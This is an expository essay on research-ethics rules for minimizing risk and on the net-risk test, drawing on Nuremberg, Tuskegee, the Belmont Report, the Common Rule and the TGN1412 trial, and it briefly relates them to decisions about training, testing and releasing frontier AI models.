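# The duty to minimize research risk and the net-risk test, applied to frontier AI development

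## Where the rules on research risk come from

Research ethics deals with how researchers may treat the people they study. Its central question is when researchers may expose some people to risk for the benefit of others. A trial of a new drug, for example, can hurt the people who take it, while most of any benefit goes to later patients. The usual answer is that researchers must first remove every risk that isn't necessary to answer their question. Any remaining risk to a participant that isn't outweighed by benefits to that same participant must then be low, and the knowledge the study is likely to produce must justify it.

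The problem is as old as controlled experiments. The standard example, which opens the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, is James Lind, surgeon of HMS Salisbury, who in 1747 chose 12 sailors with scurvy, split them into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The pair that ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week. Another pair got sea water. Lind was fairly sure that sea water was a bad idea, and gave it to them anyway, because the comparison needed it. Did Lind wrong those two men? A doctor who picked treatments this way in ordinary practice would be failing the patient, but without some such comparison nobody finds out what works. (The Royal Navy took another 50 years to adopt citrus rations, so the benefit to other sailors was slow in coming as well.)

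People impose small risks on one another all the time, for instance by driving, and others rarely ask them to justify it. Research attracts more suspicion because it can use a person as a mere means to someone else's health. Timing adds to the worry because the participant bears the risk now, while the benefit depends on further studies, a regulator's approval, a company's willingness to make the treatment and patients' ability to pay for it.

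### Nuremberg and Tuskegee

The Nuremberg Code came out of the trial of 23 Nazi defendants, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. As Shuster (1997) recounts in *Fifty Years Later*, the defense argued that the Allied countries had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, citing American malaria studies. The prosecution therefore had to explain what makes a risky experiment permissible. This was awkward because its own expert, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, conceded that the United States had no written principles for research on humans before December 1946, when the American Medical Association adopted some that Ivy had drafted for the trial. In August 1947 the American judges set out ten principles, taking much of the language from Ivy and Leo Alexander, another physician who helped the prosecution.

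The first and longest principle of the Nuremberg Code makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. The second requires that an experiment be expected to yield results for the good of society that no other method could provide, and the fourth requires experimenters to avoid all unnecessary suffering and injury. The fifth rules out experiments where there is reason in advance to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps those in which the physicians are also subjects. Under the sixth, the risk may never exceed "the humanitarian importance of the problem to be solved." The 1947 Code therefore already contained, in outline, the duty to cut needless risk and the duty to justify the risk that remains.

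By the end of the 1950s, it was widely agreed that the Code had gaps. It did not require independent review before a study began. Its rule on consent, read strictly, also forbade research on young children, on people with severe dementia and in many emergencies, however small the risk. The World Medical Association first adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, partly to fill these gaps. The Declaration lets a representative give permission for someone who cannot consent.

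Neither document stopped a study that the US Public Health Service had begun in Macon County, Alabama, in 1932. The basic facts are in CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The study initially involved 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, and aimed to record the natural course of the disease. Researchers told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and did not obtain informed consent. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press story made it public.

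The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973), written for the government, based its verdict on the study's risks and science as well as on the missing consent, which is the best-known part of the scandal. The risks were known at the start. A 1932 study had found satisfactory outcomes in 85% of patients with treated latent syphilis, against 35% of those left untreated. In the early 1940s, when the army's draft might have led to treatment for some of the men, officials gave the local draft board 256 names to leave off its treatment list so that the study could go on. The panel dated penicillin's general availability to about 1953, later than the CDC does, but even by that date the researchers continued the study for nearly twenty more years without offering the drug.

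The science was also poor. The panel found no written protocol. Researchers had moved some men from the comparison group into the syphilitic group after the men caught the disease, and most of the supposedly untreated men had received some treatment from outside doctors. In 1970 an official of the responsible branch wrote that nothing still to be learned would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis." The panel called the results "disproportionately meager compared with known risks." A study whose design cannot answer its question produces no knowledge to weigh against the harm it does. The panel still allowed that a well-designed study of untreated syphilis, with subjects who fully understood it, might have been justifiable before penicillin.

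### The Belmont Report

Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974. Lau, in *Commemorating the 50th Anniversary of the National Research Act*, describes it as a direct response to public outrage over Tuskegee. The advisory panel had asked for a permanent federal board with authority over at least all federally supported research on people. The Act instead set up an eleven-member National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its tasks included identifying the basic ethical principles behind such research and writing guidelines based on them.

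The National Commission's *Belmont Report* (1978) is named after the Smithsonian conference center where the Commission held the discussions behind it over four days in February 1976. The Commission's letter to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare is dated September 30, 1978, and the Federal Register printed the report on April 18, 1979, so writers cite it under either year. The Commission asked the department to adopt the short report in full as a statement of policy, and made no specific proposals for administrative action. The department's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

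The report sets out three principles:

- **Respect for persons** requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents and to protect those with diminished autonomy. The rules on informed consent come mainly from here.
- **Beneficence** requires them to protect people from harm and to make efforts to secure their well-being. It supports the assessment of risks and benefits.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits, and it governs the selection of subjects. One of the Commission's examples was Tuskegee, where researchers used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease that was by no means confined to them.

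Most of the rules on risk rest on beneficence. The Commission treated beneficence as an obligation, although in ordinary speech the word suggests kindness that goes beyond duty. It expressed this obligation in two rules, to do no harm and to "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms." The two rules can conflict. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard had held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. The Commission replied that avoiding harm requires knowing what is harmful, and that finding out may expose people to risk. It placed the obligation on investigators, for their own projects, and on society at large, which has to consider the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge and procedures.

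The Commission also defined "risk" carefully, as a possibility of harm. When people speak of a "small risk," they often leave it unclear whether they mean the chance of the harm or its size. A one-in-three chance of a bruise and a one-in-a-million chance of death might both be called small risks, but they require different precautions, and different people might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. "Benefit" does not express a probability, so strictly one should compare harms with benefits, and the chance of harm with the chance of benefit. People who say "the benefits outweigh the risks" tend to treat the benefit as certain and the harm as merely possible. The Commission wanted reviewers to separate the nature, probability and magnitude of a harm as clearly as they could, though it admitted that numbers would rarely be available. It had in mind psychological, legal, social and economic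 harms as well as physical ones.

The report also gives tests for when a risk is justified and distinguishes research from ordinary practice. Later rules adopted both the tests and the distinction.

### The review board and its criteria

People have to apply principles, and the Tuskegee researchers had plenty of colleagues willing to approve their study. In 1969 a committee of medical experts met for three hours and ten minutes to decide whether it should go on, and found reasons to continue. The advisory panel complained that lawyers and others from outside medicine had too little part in that decision.

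The US government settled on the review board, an independent committee that must approve a study on human subjects before it begins. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB; elsewhere the usual name is research ethics committee. Such boards predate the Belmont Report. According to the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge III*, the National Institutes of Health had required prior committee review at its own research hospital since 1953, and in 1966 the Surgeon General extended the requirement to outside research funded by the Public Health Service. The Service's in-house research, which included Tuskegee, came under a separate policy that did not require continuing review.

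Today the board's powers come from the Common Rule, the US federal regulation (45 CFR 46, subpart A) that governs federally supported research on human subjects. The Food and Drug Administration applies effectively the same rules to studies that companies submit when they seek approval for a product. Research that has no federal support and doesn't involve a regulated product can fall outside both sets of rules.

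Under the Common Rule, each review board must have at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are not, and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it, except to supply information. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it can later suspend an approved study if unexpected serious harm occurs. Officials of the institution may block a study the board has approved, but they may not authorize a study without the board's approval.

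To approve a study, the board must find that it meets all the criteria in section 46.111(a). In the wording of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), with the remaining items in paraphrase, they are:

1. "Risks to subjects are minimized." Researchers must use procedures "consistent with sound research design" that "do not unnecessarily expose subjects to risk." Where appropriate, they must also rely on procedures that the subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment.
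2. The risks that remain must be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects," as well as to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result."
3. The selection of subjects is equitable.
4. Researchers will seek informed consent from each prospective subject or from a legally authorized representative, to the extent that the rule requires it.
5. They will document that consent, unless the board properly waives the documentation.
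6. Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe.
7. Where appropriate, there are adequate protections for privacy and confidentiality.

An eighth item substitutes a shorter set of findings for these seven in certain research that reuses stored personal data or biological samples.

The first two criteria set out the duties about risk, and they have changed little. In July 2026, the Justice Department's copy of the rule, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, still had an older version of the list, which words those two criteria almost identically.

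The criteria are still hard to apply, even though their wording has been stable. The second requires a board to weigh a subject's risk against both the benefit to that subject and the knowledge gained for everybody else, but it provides no common scale. The advisory panel had called an earlier form of this requirement "perhaps the most difficult guideline for review committees to implement." The panel asked whether any addition to knowledge could, by itself, outweigh serious harm to a subject, and if so, what kind of knowledge and how much harm, but the regulation leaves these questions open.

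The Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known statement of the same duties outside the United States. The current version, from 2024, permits medical research on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them. Researchers must also minimize those risks and monitor, assess and document them throughout the study.

### Frontier AI development

The makers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, mostly work outside this system. Their work has four main stages. In a *training run*, a large cluster of computers adjusts the model's internal numerical settings, using vast quantities of data and, later, feedback on its performance, until the model becomes good at the tasks its developer cares about. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do and how it behaves, which may include whether it can break into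 computer systems or give useful help to someone making a weapon. *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of the model, such as for writing software or doing research, before or without public release. *Release* makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service on machines the developer controls or as files anyone can download and run. These stages overlap, since developers evaluate models during training and staff may be using a model long before the public can.

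Frontier AI developers build systems whose abilities they cannot fully predict, and they learn about those abilities partly by running the systems, while other people bear some of the risk. This does not look much like a clinical trial, since often nobody has enrolled or signed a consent form, and some of the people at risk may never have heard of the model. If a review board judged the decision to train, test or release a frontier model as it would judge a study, it would have to decide which risks were unnecessary and what would justify the rest. People disagree about whether anyone should judge those decisions as research.

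## What it means to minimize risk

The Common Rule's first criterion requires a sound design, no needless exposure to risk and, where appropriate, the use of procedures that subjects are already undergoing. The last requirement is the easiest to apply. Suppose a patient's doctor has ordered a spinal tap, in which a needle draws fluid from the lower back. A researcher who needs a sample of that fluid can take it from the same tap instead of ordering another. The patient would have the tap anyway, so the study adds almost no risk. Teachers College, Columbia University, uses spinal taps as an example in its advice to researchers. The criterion on weighing risks against benefits follows the same logic. Under the text at eCFR, boards count only the risks and benefits of the research itself, not those of treatment the subjects would get anyway.

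The other two demands, reducing exposure and keeping the design sound, conflict. A researcher who thinks only about exposure will keep cutting the number of people, the number of blood samples and the dose, but a sound design limits how far these can be cut. A painkiller trial with four people can injure fewer of them than a trial with four hundred, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from chance. The risk is taken to get useful results, so the Teachers College advice on minimizing risk includes making sure that the sample is large enough to give them.

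The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Belmont Report* gives more detailed guidance than the regulation. The Commission wanted researchers to cut risks to those necessary for the research objective, and reviewers to ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. It thought that risk could perhaps never be eliminated, but that considering alternative procedures could often reduce it. Where a study carries a significant risk of serious impairment, review committees should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification. This should usually be the likely benefit to the subject or, in rare cases, the fact that participation is plainly voluntary. The Commission also held that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified, even if the research question requires it.

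### Unsound design as an ethical failing

The duty to minimize risk makes scientific quality a concern for the ethics review board, as well as for funders and journals. If a study can't answer its question, none of its risk is necessary for answering it, and the study fails the test even if the only risk is a bruise from a needle. Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, say that checking scientific and social validity is one of two reasons why committees assess risks and benefits, on the ground that unscientific research is also unethical.

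Soundness comes in degrees, though. A trial with half the participants it needs may still produce data that researchers can later pool with data from other trials. A badly designed study exposes people to risk for nothing only if nobody could use its results. Otherwise, a review board has to decide how good an answer must be to count as one, and that depends on what "minimize" means.

### Three readings of "minimize"

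Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug reaches the fluid around the brain in more than trace amounts. Blood samples are nearly harmless but can't answer the question. One spinal tap on each of 20 volunteers would answer it. Three taps on each volunteer would also show how the drug's level changes over a day.

"Minimize" could mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level. Researchers would then have to take the blood samples or, better still, do nothing, since any study is riskier than not doing one. Even a milder version would cause long delays. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes how companies could bring the risk of an adverse reaction almost to zero by starting with tiny doses and raising them in tiny steps. This would add several years to a drug's development, and the working party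 suspected that society wouldn't want it.

Another reading is *the lowest risk that still answers a fixed question*. Here, the safest design that answers the question is the single tap. The extra taps fail the test because the question wasn't about the daily curve. But under this reading, if the question did require a dangerous procedure, the procedure would pass, and the board could stop it only at the weighing stage.

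The last reading is *the best trade of risk against quality of evidence*. Researchers may accept more risk for better evidence, or worse evidence for less risk, if the trade seems worthwhile. They might choose three taps if the curve is informative enough, or the blood samples if a rough guess will do. This reading will appeal to anyone used to cost-benefit analysis, but it reduces minimizing risk to weighing risk against evidence, which leaves no separate duty to minimize risk.

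The texts support the fixed-question reading. A risk can be unnecessary only in relation to some purpose, and the Commission named that purpose as the research objective. Similarly, it allowed researchers to withhold information from subjects only where the goals of the research truly required it, and told them to separate cases where disclosure would ruin the study from cases where it would merely inconvenience the investigator. The European Medicines Agency applied the same reasoning to group size in a 2007 draft of its guidance on first trials in humans. It noted that larger groups would probably give more precise data but might not be needed to meet the study's objectives.

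The trade-off reading is still partly right, because a question such as "how large is the effect?" has no natural level of precision, and choosing one means trading risk against evidence. But on the fixed-question reading, researchers make that choice openly when they set the objective, and they can't revise it later to excuse a riskier design.

### The TGN1412 trial

TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells, in the hope of treating autoimmune disease. In the first human trial, in London on March 13, 2006, eight healthy young men received infusions ten minutes apart. Six got the drug and two got salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by some of the doctors who took over the men's care, gives the clinical details. Five of the six men given the drug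 developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and all six had back pain, then fever and falling blood pressure. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, from a cytokine storm, a flood of the immune system's signaling molecules. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

The ten-minute gaps between doses protected nobody. No man's headache began sooner than 50 minutes after his dose, so the first man, dosed at 8:00, can't have had one before 8:50. According to the timetable the Royal Statistical Society published, staff were giving the drug to the fifth man by then, and they gave it to the sixth at 9:00.

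Before the trial, the company's brochure for investigators raised the possibility of a cytokine storm, and an immunologist's letter on company notepaper told the ethics committee that the risk was low but that nobody could completely exclude it. Neither the committee nor the medical assessor at the British drug regulator questioned the timing of the doses. There were grounds for confidence, since monkeys had shown no signs of illness at up to 500 times the dose per kilogram. But the drug belonged to a new class, and the trial was run because nobody knew how humans would react.

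The trial's stated primary objective was to establish safety and tolerability, and dosing one man first would have served it equally well. If the staff had then waited until the next day, they would have seen him become critically ill and stopped the trial, and the other five would never have received the drug. If he had stayed well, they could have dosed one more man each day and had data from the same six people after six days. The plan already included a wait of at least 14 days before anyone received the next, higher dose, but it lacked a similar precaution between people receiving the same dose. The working party could find no compelling reason for treating subjects simultaneously in such trials "apart from speed, cost, convenience, and reduction in variability" of data on how the body handles the drug.

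One case would probably have been convincing. In the actual trial, all six men given the drug had a severe reaction and neither of the two given salt water did, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.036 on a standard test. That is fairly weak evidence by itself, yet nobody doubted that the drug was to blame. As the working party pointed out, people were convinced by the timing and by knowing that reactions like these almost never follow a placebo. They would have had the same grounds for blaming the drug after one man reacted.

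The working party used two imaginary researchers to show when a first reaction is informative. Jones is certain that anyone who takes a certain drug has a 0.009 chance of a side effect. Smith is 99% sure that the chance is only 0.001, but thinks there is a 1% probability that it is 0.8. Smith's overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.009, so both would give the first volunteer the same warning. If that volunteer reacts, Jones still puts the second volunteer's chance at 0.009. Smith uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability that the chance is 0.8 from 0.01 to about 0.89, and so puts the second volunteer's chance of a reaction at about 0.71.

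If the example is extended to six volunteers who all take the drug at once, Smith and Jones both expect about 0.054 reactions. If the volunteers instead take it one at a time and the trial stops at the first reaction, Jones's expected number falls only to 0.053, while Smith's falls to 0.016. Waiting helps when people share a danger that nobody has seen yet. This is the usual worry with a new kind of drug, and it is part of the case for releasing AI models in stages.

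Waiting doesn't reduce the risk to the first volunteer, which is the same in either design. The working party therefore wanted separate assessments of the risk to each individual and of the number of serious side effects to expect from the whole trial. Looking only at individual risk would let a researcher claim to minimize risk without preventing any injuries. For example, if the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a drug carries a risk of 1 in 5,000, the researcher could recruit a second volunteer and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the drug and which a placebo. Each would then face a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, but one of them would still take the drug, so the expected number of injuries would be the same.

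The British regulator found that the manufacturer had made the drug properly and that staff had followed the approved protocol. In *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, a BMJ news report, the medicines-policy professor Joe Collier replied that the design was clearly not OK, and that dosing the men one at a time could have meant fewer serious reactions. Collier's argument is stronger, because following a protocol is no defense if the protocol itself exposed people to needless risk. The working party wrote that the protocol had failed to minimize harm, particularly to the five men who got the drug after the first.

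The guidance changed quickly. A British expert group recommended giving the first dose in such trials to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency's 2007 draft called for dosing participants one at a time at the start of each group in trials of "high-risk" products, and sponsors had to justify any departure. Companies objected to the high-risk label. PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* (2007) reports that the final version, which took effect on September 1, 2007, dropped the label and covered all new chemical and biological drugs except gene and cell therapies.

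The 2017 revision of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* sets out the procedure in more detail. One person receives a single dose of the drug, alongside one person on placebo if needed. Staff then observe them for an adequate period and review all the data before anyone else in the group gets a dose. Sponsors may depart from this procedure if they give a clear scientific rationale and their approach is proportionate to the risk.

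### Minimizing before weighing

TGN1412 also shows what can go wrong when reviewers rely on weighing. The British regulator assessed the ratio of benefit to risk for the healthy volunteers as "favourable," perhaps because the drug might have helped many people with autoimmune disease or blood cancers and experts thought the risk was low. But the drug would have been just as promising if the staff had waited a day before dosing each new volunteer. Its promise might have justified giving it to somebody, but not giving it to a second man before anyone knew how the first was doing, because the extra risk saved only a few days.

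Minimizing risk comes before weighing it against the benefit because an avoidable risk contributes nothing to the benefit, so the benefit can't excuse it. The Common Rule treats minimizing and weighing as separate criteria, and a study must meet both, however well it does on one. The order matters most when the potential benefit is large. A study that might cure a major disease will have a favorable ratio of benefit to risk even if it includes a good deal of avoidable risk, and a board that looks only at the ratio won't find that risk.

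### The judgment inside "unnecessary"

Bernabe and colleagues question this order. They borrow four tasks from decision studies: *analysis* sets out what might happen, *evaluation* judges how much it matters, *treatment* changes the risks, and *decision* settles whether to go ahead. Treatment comes after evaluation. In their view, a committee member who wants to remove a risk as unnecessary has already evaluated it, but "intuitively and implicitly." If they are right, minimizing risk isn't a neutral first step, because it relies on ethical judgments that no one has stated.

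How much this objection matters depends on the case. Where two designs give the same evidence and one is safer, a reviewer only has to assume that less harm is better than more, which hardly anyone will dispute. The borrowed spinal tap is close to such a case. When the designs differ in some other respect, the objection is correct. Dosing people one at a time takes longer, costs more and makes some of the data more variable. Calling simultaneous dosing unnecessary means judging that avoiding these losses doesn't justify the added risk. That is a value judgment, though surely the right one here, and the 2017 European guideline now states explicitly that sponsors shouldn't compromise safety to get data faster or for logistical reasons. A rule can therefore state the judgment in advance, so that each committee doesn't have to make it silently.

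Bernabe and colleagues would have committees use scoring methods instead. In their example, evaluators score each option on each consideration, multiply the scores by weights and add up the results. Members can use the scores to see where they disagree, which seems useful, but the scores aren't meant to settle the decision. However, adding the scores lets an advantage on one consideration offset a disadvantage on another. In their made-up comparison of two drugs, the standard drug scores 20 points better on grave adverse effects, which have a weight of 1, and the new drug scores 50 points better on administration, which has a weight of 0.4. Each advantage is worth 20 weighted points, so they cancel. A committee that chose between trial designs this way could accept a less safe design because it was more convenient, which the duty to minimize exists to prevent. Bernabe and colleagues' own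 sequence doesn't excuse avoidable risk either, since the committee still treats the risks before it makes its final decision.

### Who frames the question

The objection leads to a larger problem, because whether a risk is necessary depends on the research question, and the duty to minimize risk does not cover the choice of question.

For TGN1412, a placebo group adds little if the question is whether the drug causes severe reactions. The comparison matters if the question is tolerability, meaning how often the drug causes complaints such as headache and nausea, because people also get these on a placebo. It is then also important that people can't guess who got what. The working party compared two cautious designs for six people on the drug and six on placebo. Treating them in pairs, one of each, needs five waiting periods and allows 64 possible sequences. Treating all twelve one at a time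 in random order needs eleven waiting periods but allows 924 sequences, so the order is much harder to guess. The choice between the designs depends on how much the researchers care about tolerability, which the duty to minimize risk doesn't determine.

Tuskegee is a more disturbing example. The researchers wanted to record the natural course of untreated syphilis, which required leaving the men untreated. No change of procedure could have removed the risk without changing the question. The study failed for other reasons, including its poor science and the lies told to the men. But in a competent version of it, withholding penicillin, which people now find most appalling, would have passed the minimization test.

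The rules offer some protection. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects wanted reviewers to first examine whether the research's assumptions are valid, and in some cases to consider other ways of getting the benefits it seeks. Reviewers can therefore consider the purpose behind a research question as well as the question itself. For example, a reviewer who asked how to improve care for people with syphilis would probably not have started by leaving them untreated. The board must also weigh the importance of the knowledge sought, and one version of the net-risk test begins by checking the study's social value.

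However, reviewers mostly respond to questions that someone else has written, and whoever writes the question strongly influences which risks count as necessary. If an AI developer asks what the most capable model it can afford to build would do, answering the question requires building that model. If it asks instead whether a particular safeguard works, a much smaller model might be enough.

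## The net-risk test, step by step

After researchers have removed the risks that aren't needed to answer their question, a review board still has to judge the remaining risks. This is awkward because most studies mix different kinds of procedure. A cancer trial might give patients a promising drug, which could help them, and also take biopsies that only the researchers need. If the board weighs all the risks and benefits together, a very promising drug can make almost any number of biopsies look acceptable. The net-risk test is meant to prevent this. David Wendler and Franklin Miller published it in 2007 to replace component analysis, an older method for the same problem.

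### Component analysis

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller (a different Miller) proposed that a board should split a study into its procedures and sort these into two groups. A procedure is *therapeutic* if there is good reason to believe that participants may benefit directly from it. It is *non-therapeutic* if it serves only to answer the research question. As Bernabe and colleagues describe the method, each group then has its own conditions:

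- For a therapeutic procedure, clinical equipoise must exist, the procedure must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to its potential benefits to participants.
- For a non-therapeutic procedure, researchers must minimize the risks, and what remains must be reasonable in relation to the knowledge gained. If the participants belong to a vulnerable group, such as children, the procedure may pose no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, the risk of daily life or routine examinations.

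The study passes only if every procedure does.

The "equipoise" in *clinical equipoise* entered research ethics in 1974, when the law professor Charles Fried used the word for the state of a doctor who can't say which of two treatments would be better for a patient. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) explains why this version was unworkable. A doctor who has weighed all the evidence will nearly always lean one way, so hardly any trial could begin. If one did begin, the early results would tip the doctor's judgment long before they were statistically reliable. The trials most likely to finish would compare treatments that doctors already had good reason to think equal, and no one would learn much from them.

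Benjamin Freedman's 1987 solution was to look for uncertainty in the profession instead of in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when there is "honest professional disagreement" among expert practitioners about the preferred treatment, even if each expert is sure. Suppose some specialists prescribe drug A and others drug B. A patient may then get one or the other depending on where they live or who is on call. Choosing the drug at random in a trial treats the patient no worse, and the trial can settle the disagreement.

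Weijer and Paul Miller added a safeguard for individual patients, the *clinical judgment principle*. A doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial unless the doctor believes, on evidence that ought to convince colleagues, that this would be medically irresponsible. London thinks this brings back Fried's problem. If each camp of experts considers it irresponsible to prescribe the other camp's drug, a board could approve the trial but no doctor could enroll anyone. Patients would go on getting one drug or the other, and nobody would learn which was better.

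In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, recommended this approach (*Notice of Publication of the Executive Summary of the report*, Federal Register, 2001). It said review boards should evaluate each component of a study separately and not use the potential benefits of one to justify the risks of another. If it was unclear whether a procedure might benefit participants, boards should treat it as done purely for research. Researchers would have to remove any component with unacceptable risks and redesign the study if it couldn't work without that component.

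### The test of 2007

Wendler and Franklin Miller agreed that boards should review procedures one by one, but objected to sorting them into therapeutic and non-therapeutic. They argued that the line between the two is unclear and that boards don't need it. For example, a kidney biopsy on an apparently healthy volunteer is done for research, but it has a small chance of revealing a treatable disease. Under component analysis, a board must decide whether the biopsy is therapeutic before it knows which rules apply. The commission's advice on unclear cases would settle the label, but it would be simpler to compare the biopsy's risks directly with its benefits to the volunteer.

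The test has four steps, which Bernabe and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Minimize the risks of all the interventions in the study.
2. For each intervention, ask whether its potential clinical benefit compensates for its risks and burdens. If it does, the intervention is acceptable.
3. If it doesn't, the intervention poses a *net risk*. Ask whether this is sufficiently low and whether the intervention's social value justifies it. If either answer is no, the intervention is unacceptable.
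4. Add up the net risks of all the interventions and make sure that the total isn't excessive.

The result of the second step depends on what the board compares the intervention with. For research on children, Wendler (2006) had already proposed in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* that the board should compare it with the available alternatives, including no intervention. A drug that does more good than harm can therefore still pose a net risk if the participant could have had a better one.

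Wendler's example is a malaria trial in which all the children get the standard treatment and a random half also get an experimental drug. The researchers draw blood a few extra times and take a little more than the doctors need during some of the ordinary draws. The board can set aside the standard treatment and the ordinary draws, since the children would get these anyway. It then has to judge the experimental drug on whatever evidence exists, perhaps from adults or from other diseases. The drug might make the standard treatment work better, or the combination might be toxic. Taking the extra blood is easier to judge because it does nothing for the children, so all of its risk is net risk. The board can't dismiss this risk on the grounds that sick children are used to needles, since frequent blood draws can lead to anemia, which may make another draw more dangerous.

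The result of the comparison can vary between participants. A brain scan that is harmless for most children may be very distressing for a child with panic disorder. Wendler therefore wanted boards to assess such groups separately and to consider excluding those at much higher risk, especially if they aren't needed to answer the scientific question and stand to gain little from the study.

The test can also give different results in different places. An experimental drug may pose no net risk in a country where sick children would otherwise get nothing, but considerable net risk where clinics have something better. Wendler accepted this. Using the best treatment anywhere in the world as the comparator could deny poor children a drug that is better than anything they can get. Wendler regarded the danger that researchers will exploit poverty as a separate problem that needs its own safeguards.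 These safeguards would have to be strong, because otherwise a company could reduce a trial's net risk by moving it somewhere poorer, without making the drug any safer.

The comparison in the net-risk test is familiar from ordinary care, where doctors routinely weigh treatments against the alternatives. But as Wendler points out, any net risk makes a treatment inappropriate in ordinary care, while research may go ahead if the net risk is low enough.

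### The seven-step version

Rid and Wendler (2011), in *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research*, expanded the test. Their complaint was that guidelines require an acceptable balance of risks and benefits but hardly explain how to find out whether a study has one, so boards evaluate studies unsystematically and may fail to protect some participants. Their version has seven steps:

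1. Ensure and enhance the study's social value.
2. Identify the research interventions.
3. Evaluate and reduce the risks to participants.
4. Evaluate and enhance the potential benefits to participants.
5. Decide whether any intervention poses net risks.
6. Decide whether the potential benefits of other interventions justify those net risks.
7. Decide whether the study's social value justifies the net risks that remain.

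The main addition is an opening step, in which the board must check that the methods are sound and that the study has at least a minimum of social value, and then look for ways to learn more from it. Under the 2007 test, the board considered social value only after it had found a net risk, so a study with no social value could pass if none of its interventions posed a net risk to participants.

The fourth step gives researchers another way to reduce a net risk. For instance, they might have a doctor read every research scan and tell participants about any treatable disease. The scan would be as risky as before, but the possible benefit to the participant would justify more of that risk.

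The sixth step is more controversial because it allows what the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had ruled out. Suppose a trial offers patients a drug much better than anything they can get elsewhere, on condition that they have a biopsy. The patients may reasonably think the drug's benefit outweighs the biopsy's risk, but the researchers could give them the drug without the biopsy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore argues that the biopsy still needs its own justification. This seems right if the biopsy serves only the research question. If doctors need it to give the drug safely, the biopsy is part of the treatment, and there is no objection to counting the drug's benefit.

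Bernabe and colleagues found another weakness in the seven steps, which require the board to list the interventions but not the potential harms and benefits of each before evaluating them. A shorter version taught in a bioethics course at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) partly addresses this by having reviewers "identify and minimize" the risks and identify the benefits. Reviewers then ask whether the benefits to participants justify the risks and, only if the answer is no, whether the net risks are acceptable.

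### Three kinds of net risk

An intervention can leave a participant worse off in three ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, following Rid and Wendler.

An *absolute net risk* arises when an intervention's risks to a person exceed its benefits to them. The kidney biopsy on a healthy volunteer is an example, because the chance that it would reveal a hidden disease is too small to make it worth having. If the chance were large enough, doctors would probably offer the biopsy as part of ordinary care.

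A *relative net risk* arises when the benefits make up for the risks but an available alternative would serve the person better. Suppose researchers compare a cheap drug with an expensive one that works somewhat better, to find out whether the improvement is worth the extra money. The cheap drug helps the patients who get it, but the expensive one would have helped them more.

An *indirect net risk* arises when an intervention is a good choice in itself but makes another intervention riskier or less beneficial. For example, an experimental cancer drug might make the patient's other drugs less effective. A board that reviewed each intervention in isolation could easily miss this.

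Treating a harm can also bring new risks. A spinal tap sometimes causes a bad headache, which doctors may treat by injecting the patient's own blood near the spine. A full count of the tap's risks would include the risks of that injection. It would also include psychological, social and financial harms, such as an injured participant's expenses.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They all measure serious harms per 100 participants, so a benefit of 5 means that a drug prevents five serious harms that the illness would have caused.

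| Intervention | Benefit | Risk | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Standard drug | 4.5 | 1 | +3.5 |
| Research biopsy | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The new drug poses no absolute net risk because it prevents more harm than it causes. But participants could have had the standard drug, which is better for them by 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the new drug has a relative net risk of 0.5. The biopsy has no benefit, so its absolute net risk is 0.1. The total for someone who gets both is 0.6, which means that if 1,000 people get both, the board should expect about six more serious harms than under ordinary care.

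A board that judged the study as a whole and compared it with no treatment would instead calculate 5 − 2 − 0.1 = 2.9 and conclude that the participants gain a lot. The researchers could add more biopsies, and the balance would stay positive until the biopsies' combined risk reached 3.

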